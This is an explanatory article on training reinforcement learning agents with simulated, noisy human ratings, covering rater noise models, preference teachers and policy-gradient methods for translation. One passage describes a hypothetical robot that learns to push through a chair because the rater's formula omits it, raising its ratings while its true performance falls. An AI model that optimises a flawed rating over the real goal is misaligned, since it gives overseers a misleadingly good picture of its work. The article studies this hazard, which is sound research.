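# Training reinforcement learning agents on noisy simulated human ratings

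## Agents, ratings and the reasons for simulating the rater

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, receives numbers called rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. In the textbook case, a programmer writes the rule that produces the rewards. For many tasks nobody knows how to write such a rule, so researchers have people watch the agent and rate what it does. Ratings from people take time and money, so much of the research replaces them with a simulated rater, which is a program, or lately a language model, that produces ratings with human-like errors.

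### A robot crossing a room

In a simple example, a small robot starts at one wall of a room and has to reach a door in the opposite wall, with a chair in the way and a person watching. At every moment the robot is in some state, which here consists of its own position and the positions of the chair and the door. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the usual condition that the state should include everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. In each state the robot takes an action, such as a step forward or to the left. Its policy is the rule that picks the action, usually a set of probabilities. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a piece of it is a segment.

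Let reaching the door earn a reward of 10, hitting the chair −2, and every other step 0. On one run the robot goes straight ahead, hits the chair on its second step, pushes past it and reaches the door on its fourth. On another run it walks round the chair and needs six steps. To compare the two, researchers add up the rewards along each trajectory, and usually give later rewards less weight. The result is the discounted return:

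G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the detour is better, with a return of 0.59 × 10 = 5.90 against 0.9 × (−2) + 0.729 × 10 = 5.49 for the straight run. With γ = 0.8, the straight run is better, with 3.52 against 3.28, because the two extra steps now reduce the return by more than the collision does. The discount factor therefore partly determines what counts as good behaviour. Santana justifies discounting on the grounds that distant rewards are uncertain. Discounting also keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9.

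A return describes one run. A value function estimates the average return from a given state over all the runs that could follow under the current policy. If the robot takes each route half the time, the value of its starting position is 5.70, midway between the two returns. The spot just past the chair, two steps from the door, has a value of 9 even though the step that led there earned −2, because value counts only future rewards.

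The agent learns by changing the probabilities its policy assigns to actions. In REINFORCE, the simplest method, the agent completes a trajectory and computes the return that followed each action. It then adjusts the policy by an amount proportional to that return, making the action more probable if the return was positive and less probable if it was negative. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this as reinforcing good behaviours and reducing the chance of bad ones.

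In the robot example, both returns are positive, so REINFORCE makes whichever route the robot took more probable, including the one through the chair. The detour becomes more probable only on average, because its updates are slightly larger, and the average gain depends on the difference of 0.41 between the two returns. Adding the same amount to every return would leave that average gain unchanged, so many algorithms first subtract the value of the state. With a state value of 5.70, the straight run's return is about 0.2 below expectation and the detour's about 0.2 above, and each run now shifts the policy toward the detour. Even with perfect rewards, then, the agent must detect small differences despite considerable random variation, and errors in the rewards add to the difficulty.

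### What a rating tells the agent

So far the rewards have come from a rule, but the person watching the robot may care about things that no rule mentions, such as whether it came alarmingly close to her feet. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of test tasks for agents that learn from preferences, names cooking and driving as tasks whose reward is hard to specify. Judging a task is also often easier than doing it. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) argues for feedback over demonstration partly because a trainer who cannot fly a helicopter can still see whether the agent flies it well.

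The watcher can give either a rating, which is an absolute score for one piece of behaviour, such as one to five stars, or a preference, which picks the better of two pieces. Both differ from the true reward, the measure of quality that the experimenter knows but the agent never sees. In the robot's case, the true reward is the rule with the 10 and the −2, which shows exactly which step went wrong and how much it reduced the reward.

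*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argues for ratings over preferences. A preference between two clips carries a single bit of information. It doesn't show how much better the preferred clip was, or whether both were bad. If the robot spins on the spot in one clip and drives into the chair and stops in the other, the watcher may prefer the spinning, but an agent that knows only her preference cannot tell that neither run came near the door. Two one-star ratings would make that clear. A rating on a five-star scale carries up to about 2.3 bits, and it requires one clip instead of two.

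Ratings, for their part, can hide small differences in return. Suppose the scale has a boundary at every two points of return, so that anything from 4 up to 6 earns three stars. The two successful crossings, with returns of 5.49 and 5.90, then get the same rating, and the agent has no reason to avoid the chair. A preference between the two would favour the detour. Ratings separate good behaviour from bad well, but they need a fine scale to separate good from slightly better, and a fine scale is harder for the rater to use. People also use scales differently, so one watcher's "good" is another's "ok". This problem largely disappears when each watcher only compares behaviours.

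White and colleagues found that the advantage of ratings over preferences depended on the number of rating classes, and that no single number was best. They trained two simulated walking robots on ratings computed from the true reward, with evenly spaced boundaries between the classes, and compared the results with training on preferences. Ratings beat preferences with five or six classes for the robot called Walker, and with two or three for the four-legged Quadruped. Finer scales made Quadruped perform worse, possibly because of where the boundaries fell.

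Rating seems to take less effort than comparing. Participants in the same study found it less demanding and less frustrating. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which proposes another way of learning from ratings, cites that finding, and its own participants also reported a low mental workload.

Neither kind of feedback identifies which decisions earned it. An agent given three stars for a whole crossing cannot tell from them that the second step was the bad one, and has to work this out over many runs, a problem known as credit assignment. Rating every step narrows the search, but a rating may then reflect what the step leads to as well as the step itself. A watcher who presses "good" as the robot pushes past the chair may be thinking of the door that is now within reach, in which case her rating resembles a value more than a reward. Knox and Stone accept this reading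 and assume that an attentive trainer already takes long-term effects into account, so their agent chooses the action that it predicts will earn the most approval at that moment and does not add up future approval.

### Putting a program in the watcher's place

With a simulated rater, a program computes the true return after the robot crosses the room, distorts it, and gives the agent only the distorted number as a rating. The agent learns from this rating, but the experimenter judges the agent on the true return. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) call the true score s. The learner observes only a number s′ drawn from a distribution pert(s), and success is measured by the average of s.

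The last step matters because ratings and quality can move in opposite directions. If a simulated rater's formula leaves out the chair, it scores the straight run at 7.29, which earns four stars, while the detour stays at 5.90 and three stars. An agent that learns from these ratings will learn to take the straight run through the chair. Its average rating rises from three stars to four, which would look like an improvement to anyone who checked only the ratings, but its true return falls from 5.90 to 5.49.

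This check is seldom possible with a human rater, since nobody can read the reward function in her head. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason for simulating teachers, their word for raters. Their simulated teachers derive every answer from a known reward, so the researchers can divide the average true return of an agent trained on preferences by that of an agent trained on the true reward. If the robot averaged 4.8 after learning from a flawed rater and 5.8 after learning from the true reward, its normalised return would be 0.83, and the other 17 per cent would be the share of return lost by learning from the rater.

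The more everyday reason to simulate the rater is speed, since a program answers at once. Lee and colleagues benchmarked two algorithms on four tasks with six kinds of simulated teacher and repeated each experiment ten times, for about 480 training runs in all. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues report that contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. At four seconds each, and assuming a thousand comparisons per run, a benchmark of that size would take more than 500 hours of human attention, and the same again after any change to the algorithms.

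Human ratings are expensive because raters are paid for their time. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that uses language models in place of crowdworkers to compare a chatbot's answers, reports that one set of human training preferences cost $3,000 at a median wage of $21 an hour. Evaluating a single model on 805 instructions cost another $242. The training preferences are a one-off expense, but the evaluation cost recurs with every model researchers want to test, which discourages them from trying many small variations.

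Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, add that people make controlled comparisons difficult because they differ in knowledge and teaching style. Someone who has trained one agent also brings that experience to the next, so the second algorithm gets a more experienced teacher than the first. Hiring new participants each time avoids this but costs more. A simulated user starts every experiment from the same condition, and the experimenter can change one of its traits while holding the rest fixed. *B-Pref* works this way, adding one flaw at a time to an otherwise perfect teacher. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does too. Its simulated users start with optimal advice on how to drive a car up a hill, and the experimenters then degrade that advice by setting its accuracy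 and availability.

A simulated rater of this kind gives the experimenter control, but it needs an existing solution to the problem. Bignold and colleagues acknowledge that such raters can therefore test agents only on problems that somebody has already solved, and that they are no replacement for people. Ratings are most useful where nobody can write the reward down, and this kind of simulation is impossible there. Experiments with simulated raters therefore show how an algorithm handles errors that the experimenter thought to include. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) discuss a well-regarded method that turns a trainer's verdicts directly into a policy. It had outperformed its rivals, but with a simulated trainer, so they ask for experiments with human users before anyone relies on the result.

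### A short history

Cobot, one of the first agents to learn from human feedback, took part in the social life of an online text world and adapted to the reactions of the people there. In 2009 Knox and Stone presented TAMER, in which a trainer rewards or punishes the agent step by step and the agent learns to predict the trainer's approval. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues brought human feedback to deep learning by having people compare clips one to two seconds long. For comparison, they also used a synthetic rater built from the real reward. The same year Nguyen and colleagues trained translation systems on simulated ratings that they had made coarse, variable and skewed to imitate human ones. Benchmarks and methods for studying flawed teachers followed in 2021. Since then researchers have increasingly used large pretrained models as raters. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning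 to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses models that process both images and text to rate trajectories, and *Large Reward Models* (2026) trains such models to produce rewards for robots. By October 2026 the idea had spread to conversation. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains agents against simulated users learned from data, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares simulated ratings with those that real users gave to 909 conversations. These newer raters score behaviour directly instead of distorting a true reward, so researchers need an outside standard to measure how far the ratings err.

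## How a simulated rater turns a true reward into a flawed rating

A simulated rater that starts from the true reward needs a rule for distorting it. Existing rules range from one line of arithmetic to a small program with five settings, and only a few are based on measurements of real raters.

### Rounding, noise and skew

Nguyen and colleagues wrote three such rules for their translation system. Their true score s runs from 0 to 1 and comes from BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. They treat this score as an expert's rating.

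The simplest distortion is rounding. People usually rate on a scale with only a few levels, and demanding finer judgements can discourage them without making the ratings any better. The rule is

s′ = round(g × s) / g

where g sets how fine the scale is and g + 1 is the number of levels. With g = 5, a true score of 0.62 becomes 0.6, because 5 × 0.62 = 3.1, which rounds to 3. With g = 1 only two ratings remain, like thumbs down and thumbs up, and 0.62 becomes 1. So does every other score above 0.5, which means that a passable translation and a perfect one now look the same. Even a six-level scale can be coarser than it seems. Most BLEU scores lie much closer to 0 than to 1, so the upper levels often stay empty.

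The second rule adds noise. To find out how much human ratings scatter, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 translated sentences, each of which several crowdworkers had scored for how well it conveyed the meaning of a reference translation. They took a sentence's average rating as its true score and looked at how far the individual ratings strayed from it. Raters largely agreed about very bad and very good translations. In the middle they did not, and a sentence that averaged 50 out of 100 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80. Two straight lines approximate the standard deviation σ, a measure of the typical distance from the average:

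σ(s) = 0.64s − 0.02 for s below 50

σ(s) = 67 − 0.67s for s of 50 or more

The simulated rating is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean s and variance λσ(s)². Setting λ to 1 reproduces the human scatter, while smaller values narrow it and larger values widen it. With λ at 1 and a true score of 62, the standard deviation is 67 − 0.67 × 62, or about 25 points, so roughly a third of the simulated ratings differ from the true score by more than that.

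In the upper half of the scale, the formula equals 0.67 × (100 − s), so the standard deviation is two-thirds of the distance from the true score to 100. About 7 per cent of the simulated ratings therefore exceed 100, whatever the true score in that half. Capping ratings at 100 lowers their average, by about 0.8 points for a true score of 62. Without the cap, the errors cancel out over many ratings. The error is random in the sense that, for a given true score, it does not depend on what the agent did.

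Skew, the third distortion, imitates raters who are consistently harsh or generous:

s′ = s^ρ

A harsh rater with ρ = 2 turns a translation's score of 0.62 into 0.38, while an encouraging rater with ρ = 0.5 turns it into 0.79. Skew preserves the order of scores but changes the distances between them. At ρ = 2, the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 grows to 0.17, while the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 shrinks to 0.03. A very harsh rater therefore gives an agent early in training little to learn from, since with ρ = 4 a score of 0.3 falls to 0.008. Asking the same rater again does not help, because the error recurs. Errors like this, which depend on some feature of the rater, the behaviour or the moment, are called systematic.

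Of the three distortions, noise did the most damage when Nguyen and colleagues trained their system on the distorted scores.

Experiments with simulated robots use similar methods, usually based on less human data. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compute the discounted return of segments of up to 50 steps. They divide the range of returns into ten equal-width bins and use the bin number as a rating from 1 to 10. They then add truncated Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10β, so β = 0.1 produces a typical error of about one point. Before truncation, the noise has the same spread for poor, middling and excellent behaviour, unlike the scatter among the translation raters. Metz and colleagues call for studies with people to find realistic values. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* adds no noise, so its simulated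 ratings depend only on which two thresholds the return falls between.

### The confusion matrix

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe errors on a discrete scale with a confusion matrix. This is a table with one row for each true reward level and one column for each level that the agent may receive instead. The entry in row j and column k is a probability:

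c(j, k) = P(the agent receives level k, given that the true level is j)

The matrix below shows, in percentages, where six true scores end up after applying the noise that Nguyen and colleagues fitted and then rounding with g = 5. Noisy scores beyond either end of the scale count as the level at that end. Rows may not add up to exactly 100 because the percentages are rounded.

| True score | Rated 0 | Rated 0.2 | Rated 0.4 | Rated 0.6 | Rated 0.8 | Rated 1 |
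|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 57 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 23 | 30 | 23 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 22 | 29 | 22 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 54 | 23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A translation with a true reward of 0.6 gets the correct rating only 29 per cent of the time, and it gets the top rating 13 per cent of the time. The rows at the two ends show no error because the true reward is the average human rating, and a sentence can average 100 out of 100 only if every rater gave it 100. Using the average also hides any error that all the raters share, since a shared error shifts the average too.

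With only two reward levels, good and bad, two numbers describe the whole matrix. The error rate e₊ is the probability that a good step receives the bad rating, and e₋ is the probability that a bad step receives the good one. Suppose the watcher in the robot example overlooks 10 per cent of the good steps and praises 30 per cent of the bad ones. Good steps then earn praise 90 per cent of the time and bad steps 30 per cent of the time. The difference is 0.6, where a perfect rater would produce a difference of 1. In general, the share of the true difference that survives on average is the signal factor

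J = 1 − e₊ − e₋

At J = 0 the ratings carry no information about the true reward, and at negative values the rater praises bad steps more often than good ones.

A confusion matrix can describe many kinds of flawed rating. Rounding and skew put all of a row's probability in one column, and noise spreads it over several. But somebody has to choose or estimate the probabilities. Each row must add up to 1, so a five-star scale needs 20 of them and a ten-point scale needs 90. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and replace each reward with the middle of its interval. Narrower intervals lose less detail but make the matrix larger.

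Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, keep the reward continuous. Their generalised confusion matrix determines how many intervals the reward moves up or down. With five intervals between 0 and 1, a reward of 0.62 lies in the fourth. If the matrix sends it to the second, it drops by two interval widths, to 0.22. Chen and colleagues prove that this scheme can approximate any continuous distortion that stays within the range, with an error of at most one interval width. Fifty intervals would limit the error to 0.02, but the matrix would have 2,500 entries.

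Wang and colleagues, who use the matrix mainly to correct rewards, assume that the error rates do not depend on the state. Chen and colleagues likewise let the error depend only on the true reward. In each model, two runs with the same true reward have the same chance of a wrong rating, even if the robot reaches the door smoothly on one and lurches towards it on the other.

### Ratings as ordered categories

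A confusion matrix can have any pattern of errors, including one in which a rater confuses five stars with one star more often than with four. The ordered-category model rules this out by giving the rater a single noisy impression of quality. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, a method for learning from several kinds of feedback at once, use it both to simulate ratings and to learn from them. In this model the rater compares the impression with a series of boundaries, called cutpoints, and gives k stars if it falls between cutpoints ψₖ₋₁ and ψₖ. For a segment with return R, the probability of k stars is

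P(k stars) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R), with F(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The lowest cutpoint is minus infinity and the highest is plus infinity, so every impression gets some rating.

In the robot example, a scale with a boundary at every two points of return gave three stars to both the detour, with a return of 5.90, and the run through the chair, with 5.49. With cutpoints at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the ordered-category model gives the detour three stars with a probability of 39 per cent and four stars with 37 per cent. The detour averages 3.43 stars, while the run through the chair averages 3.24. The noise reveals a difference that exact rounding hid, because the better run crosses the boundary to four stars more often. However, the agent would need around 170 ratings of each route before the difference in averages is twice its standard error.

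The cutpoints also determine what each star rating means. Baur and colleagues simulate five rating levels and place the cutpoints at percentiles of the returns in their sample, so that each level comes up about equally often. A five-star trajectory is therefore in roughly the top fifth of the sample, however good or bad the sample is. Real raters spread their ratings less evenly. In the user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, some participants put only one trajectory in some of their rating classes.

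A learner that uses this model also has to assume how noisy the rater is. Baur and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong assumption in three small grid worlds by adding extra Gaussian noise to the impressions that the learner did not account for. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is near-optimal, the scores of agents that learned from ratings alone fell from 41 to 30 in one world, from 59 to 30 in another and from 60 to 36 in the third. These figures are rough because each is based on only ten runs, and the drop from 41 to 30 is within the margin of error.

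### A simulated teacher for preferences

With a single cutpoint, the ordered-category model gives the probability that a segment beats a fixed standard. Replacing the standard with a second segment turns it into the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Lee and colleagues built their simulated teacher around it. For two segments A and B, each H steps long, the formula is

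P(A preferred to B) = exp(βS_A) / (exp(βS_A) + exp(βS_B))

S = r_H + γr_(H−1) + γ²r_(H−2) + …

where S is a weighted sum of the true rewards in a segment, starting from its last step.

The rationality constant β determines how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. Suppose the robot waits at the door after its shorter run, so that both clips last six steps. Without discounting, the detour earns a total reward of 10 and the run through the chair earns 8. The teacher prefers the detour with a probability of 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 0.1. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows, its probability of picking the better clip approaches 1. The effect of a given β depends on the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplied every reward by ten, a teacher with β = 1 would almost never get this pair wrong.

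The discount factor γ makes the teacher short-sighted by reducing the weight of earlier rewards, on the theory that people remember the end of a clip best. An agent's discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards instead. If two clips differ only in whether the robot hits the chair at the start or at the end, a short-sighted teacher prefers the clip with the early collision. At γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65 per cent of the total weight, and the first step carries almost none.

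The teacher has three more settings. The first, ε, is the probability that it reverses its answer, like a person who presses the wrong button. These mistakes are equally likely for every pair, whereas the errors that β produces occur mostly on pairs of similar value. At ε = 0.1, an otherwise perfect teacher will rate a robot stuck in a corner above one that reached the door one time in ten. The other two settings make the teacher skip a query if neither segment reaches a minimum value, and declare a tie if the two values differ by less than a threshold.

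Lee and colleagues tie both thresholds to the agent's progress because the scale of rewards differs from task to task. Each threshold is a tenth of the current agent's average return per segment. If an agent averages 500 over a 1,000-step episode, it averages 25 over a 50-step segment, so each threshold is 2.5. When the agent's average return per episode reaches 900, each threshold rises to 4.5. The teacher therefore becomes more demanding as the agent improves.

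Each of the five flawed teachers tested differed from the perfect one in a single respect: β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, skipped queries or ties. The tasks were to make a two-legged and a four-legged robot walk, and to have a robot arm press a button or sweep an object into place. Two algorithms each used the teachers' answers to train a reward model, a function that predicts rewards. One was an updated version of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues. The other was PEBBLE, which begins by exploring varied behaviour so that the teacher has something to compare. PEBBLE did better on most of the tasks.

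Both algorithms did fairly well when every answer was correct, even if the teacher skipped some queries or declared ties. They often did poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers, whether through β or ε. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that trains the reward model to be slightly less certain of each answer, helped only marginally.

On the four-legged robot, the teachers that skipped queries or declared ties produced better agents than the perfect teacher did. Ties plausibly helped because they train the reward model to give the two segments similar values. A perfect teacher has to choose one segment even when the two differ only slightly, and its answer is then the same as if the difference were large. Another result from the same robot fits this explanation: when PEBBLE chose the pairs its reward model was least certain about, it received more ties than with other ways of choosing, and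 its agents earned higher returns.

The results show that these algorithms are sensitive to wrong answers, but not how much a particular person's mistakes would affect them. Lee and colleagues chose the 10 per cent error rate and the other settings themselves, and they acknowledge that a teacher with a single flaw may not behave like a real person. Their program can combine several flaws in one teacher, but someone would still have to measure which combination produces behaviour like people's.

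### What the models leave out

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that models that treat people as rational apart from some noise are too simple, and that realistic models must be personal, contextual and dynamic. In all the models above except the short-sighted teacher, the behaviour in a clip affects the rating error only through its true reward. People also make mistakes because of how a clip looks. They may confuse two similar movements or overlook a partly hidden ball.

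Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the constant ε with a function N(A, B), the probability that the answer for trajectories A and B is reversed. In one version, N is higher when the two trajectories resemble each other. In another, it depends on the forces in the robot's joints, since large forces can make a movement look unstable and hard to judge. A third version reverses the answers on pairs that the learned reward model can barely distinguish. Li and colleagues reversed 10 to 40 per cent of the answers in each way and compared the effects with those of uniform reversals at the same rate. The agents learned with RIME, an algorithm designed to detect and filter out uniform errors.

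At an error rate of 10 per cent, the agent did worse under errors that depended on content than under uniform errors in 83 per cent of the comparisons on three walking and running robots. Higher rates produced large differences in both directions. With 40 per cent of the answers reversed, a running robot averaged a return of 309 under uniform errors and 2 when the errors fell on pairs that the reward model could barely separate. A walking robot averaged 120 under uniform errors and 360 when the errors fell on pairs of similar trajectories. Li and colleagues suggest that similar trajectories tend to have similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm.

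They found the same pattern when a small vision-language model acted as the teacher in a pole-balancing task. The model misjudged about 46 per cent of the pairs, close to guessing, but most of these were pairs of similar images. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 under uniform errors at the same rate. A simulated rater with a realistic error rate can therefore do much more or much less harm than a real rater if its errors fall on the wrong pairs. Nguyen and colleagues note a related gap in their own noise model. The spread of the noise depends only on the score, although real noise probably also depends on the sentence.

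Their noise model also mixes one person's inconsistency with lasting differences between people, because it measures how far individual ratings lie from the average of several raters. If one rater always scores 15 points below the average and another always scores 15 points above it, the pooled data looks like random scatter. But an agent that learns from only one of them faces a constant bias, and more ratings from the same person will not remove it.

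The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* chose how many rating classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. A simulated rater that uses thresholds does this only when the returns fall on either side of a threshold. Some of the participants' differences may reflect preferences that the task's reward function leaves out, and those would be errors only by the experimenter's standard.

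A single harshness setting such as ρ may be too simple to model even one person. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analyses reviewers' scores for recorded interviews with an AI agent. The reviewers differed in harshness on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all on questions of fact, such as whether the video froze. A reviewer could be stricter than a colleague on the graded questions and more lenient in flagging serious faults. To imitate such a reviewer, a simulation would need a separate harshness setting for each kind of question.

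Standards can also drift. If both reviewers gradually become stricter while the agent improves, its scores may stay the same. Shared drift cannot be detected from the scores alone, so *Reliability of AI Agents* has to assume that none took place. A simulation could easily include drift by raising ρ a little after every hundred ratings. The experimenter, who knows the true reward, could then separate the drift from the agent's progress. The rising thresholds of Lee and colleagues are similar, but they depend on the agent's performance rather than on how long the teacher has been rating.

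These rater models also leave out fatigue, because their error settings are the same for the first clip and the thousandth. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that prolonged psychological strain can change what raters prefer as well as make them less consistent. If a fifth of all ratings came from people under such strain, and it raised their scores for one kind of answer by 10 points, the average score for that kind of answer would be 2 points too high, however many raters took part. The paper's argument is mathematical, and whether strain has this effect is still an open question. The paper's proposed audit of trained models could reveal the predicted pattern in their answers, but showing that strain caused it would require data on individual raters or a controlled experiment.

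## Learning directly from one score at the end of an episode

Credit assignment is hardest when an agent makes many decisions and receives a single rating at the end. In machine translation, for example, the system writes a sentence one word at a time, and a reader may then rate the whole sentence from one to five stars, as in a rating box that Facebook has shown with its translations.

In their 2017 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained a translation system using one rating per completed sentence. The state consists of the source sentence and the words written so far, and each action adds one word from a vocabulary of 50,000. A twenty-word sentence has about 10⁹⁴ possible translations, and the system gets a rating for only one of them. It receives neither a correct translation nor any indication of where its mistakes are.

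### How BLEU rates a sentence

The true reward in this experiment is BLEU, a measure that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Bleu*. It compares a translation with a person's translation of the same sentence, called the reference. BLEU calculates the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, reduced if the translation is shorter than the reference.

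A single translated sentence often shares no run of four words with the reference, which would make the geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues use a variant from *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) that adds one to both the number of matches and the total number of runs for each run length of two or more words. The table shows this calculation for three translations of a German headline whose reference is "heavy thunderstorm over the capital".

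| Translation | Single words | Runs of two | Runs of three | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy storm over the capital | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.53 |
| heavy thunderstorm over the village | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.75 |
| violent thunderstorm above the capital | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.38 |

The second translation scores highest despite putting the storm in the wrong place, and the third scores lowest despite being a fair paraphrase. Researchers usually multiply BLEU by 100, so a rise from 0.53 to 0.54 is a gain of one point.

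### The policy gradient from one sample

Let P(y) be the probability that the system produces translation y of a given source sentence, and R(y) the rating that y receives. Training should adjust the system's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, to raise the average rating:

average rating = Σ P(y) R(y)

The sum runs over all possible translations. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Changing the parameters affects the probabilities but not the rating of any given translation, so

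∇(average rating) = Σ R(y) ∇P(y) = Σ P(y) R(y) ∇log P(y)

The second step uses the fact that ∇log P(y) equals ∇P(y) / P(y). It turns the sum over 10⁹⁴ translations into an average over translations that the system itself produces. One sampled translation ŷ therefore gives an estimate that is correct on average:

R(ŷ) ∇log P(ŷ)

The estimate needs the rating but no formula for how the rater arrived at it, so it works for human raters as well as simulated ones. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, which makes the logarithm a sum:

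R(ŷ) × [∇log P(ŷ₁) + ∇log P(ŷ₂ | ŷ₁) + … + ∇log P(ŷₘ | ŷ₁ … ŷₘ₋₁)]

Every word in a translation gets the same multiplier. If "heavy storm over the capital" earns 0.53, the update reinforces the incorrect word "storm" with the same weight as the four correct words. The mistake shows up only over many samples, where translations with "thunderstorm" as the second word earn more on average.

A simplified case shows how noisy this is. Suppose the system writes sentences of 18 words, the average length in the study, and gets each word right half the time, independently of the others. The rating is the share of words that are right. Correcting one word raises the rating by 1/18, or about 0.06, while chance variation in the other 17 typically shifts it by 0.11 in either direction. The system also multiplies each word's update by the whole rating, which averages about 0.5, whether the word was right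 or wrong. The update for any one word therefore has a standard deviation about 18 times its average. The system would have to average 341 samples of the same sentence to reduce the standard deviation to the size of the average update, but in the experiment it gets only one.

### Subtracting the expected rating

The remedy is the same as for the robot, which is to subtract the expected result. It works because, for any number b that does not depend on which word comes next,

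Σ P(a) b ∇log P(a) = b ∇Σ P(a) = b ∇1 = 0

where a runs over all possible next words. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of the sum is zero. Subtracting b therefore leaves the average update unchanged and affects only its variance.

Nguyen and colleagues subtract the value of the state, V(ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁), which here is the average final rating that follows from the words already written. The multiplier for word t becomes

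R(ŷ) − V(ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁)

This difference is the advantage. In the simplified case, subtracting the overall average of 0.5 reduces the number of samples needed for each word from 341 to 17. Using an exact V instead doesn't reduce it further for the first word, but reduces it to 8 for the tenth. V already accounts for everything that happened earlier, so the only remaining noise is luck with later words. The last word has no words after it, so a single sample gives the exact update.

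The same pattern appears in the headline. Suppose V is 0.55 before the first word, 0.60 after "heavy" and 0.45 after "heavy storm", and the finished sentence scores 0.53. The multiplier is −0.02 for "heavy", −0.07 for "storm" and +0.08 for "over". The update discourages the mistake, "storm", most strongly, and reinforces "over" because the sentence scored higher than its first two words suggested. It also slightly discourages "heavy" because of the mistake that followed it, and only further samples will correct that.

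Nobody knows V exactly, so a second neural network, the critic, has to learn it. The critic takes the source sentence and the words generated so far as input and outputs one number. Training reduces the squared difference between this number and the finished translation's rating. The average rating is the prediction that minimizes the expected squared error, so the critic's output approaches V even though each translation has only one rating.

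At each step, the algorithm takes a source sentence, samples one translation and gets one rating. It then uses the advantages to update the translation system and the squared errors to update the critic. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues process 64 sentences at a time and combine their updates.

Even a crude baseline can help a lot. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) took a German–English system trained on other material and adapted it to TED talks, using BLEU as the simulated rating. The single-sample gradient without a baseline raised the system's score on unseen talks from 19.74 to 22.34. When a running average of past ratings was subtracted from each rating, the score reached 24.31. BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline the update reinforces even poor translations.

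### Why scoring every next word failed

Nguyen and colleagues first tried a more ambitious critic. It estimates Q, the average final rating if the system writes a particular word next and then continues as usual. After "heavy", such a critic assigns separate values to "thunderstorm", "storm" and every other word in the vocabulary. The update then uses all of them:

Σₜ Σₐ Q(ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁, a) ∇P(a | ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁)

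If the critic's values were right, this would be far more efficient, since the system would learn about 50,000 words at each position instead of one. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) had made it work for translation. Its critic could read the reference translation and received a reward after every word, equal to the change in the BLEU score of the unfinished sentence. Neither is available when a reader rates only the finished sentence, and Nguyen and colleagues could not get reasonable results from this kind of critic.

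Part of the trouble comes from words the system almost never writes. The critic learns from ratings only about words that appeared in sampled translations, so its values for all other words are guesses. If it overvalues a rare word, the update makes that word more probable even though no rater has approved of it. Bahdanau and colleagues saw this happen and added a penalty that pulls the values of all words toward their mean. Without the penalty, BLEU in a German–English test fell from 23.16 to 20.55.

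Giving the whole score at the end instead of word-by-word rewards reduced performance much less, from 23.16 to 22.61. Delay alone therefore seems a weak explanation for the failure in the later study. The missing reference may matter more, but these comparisons cannot show whether it does, because the critic had access to the reference in all of them.

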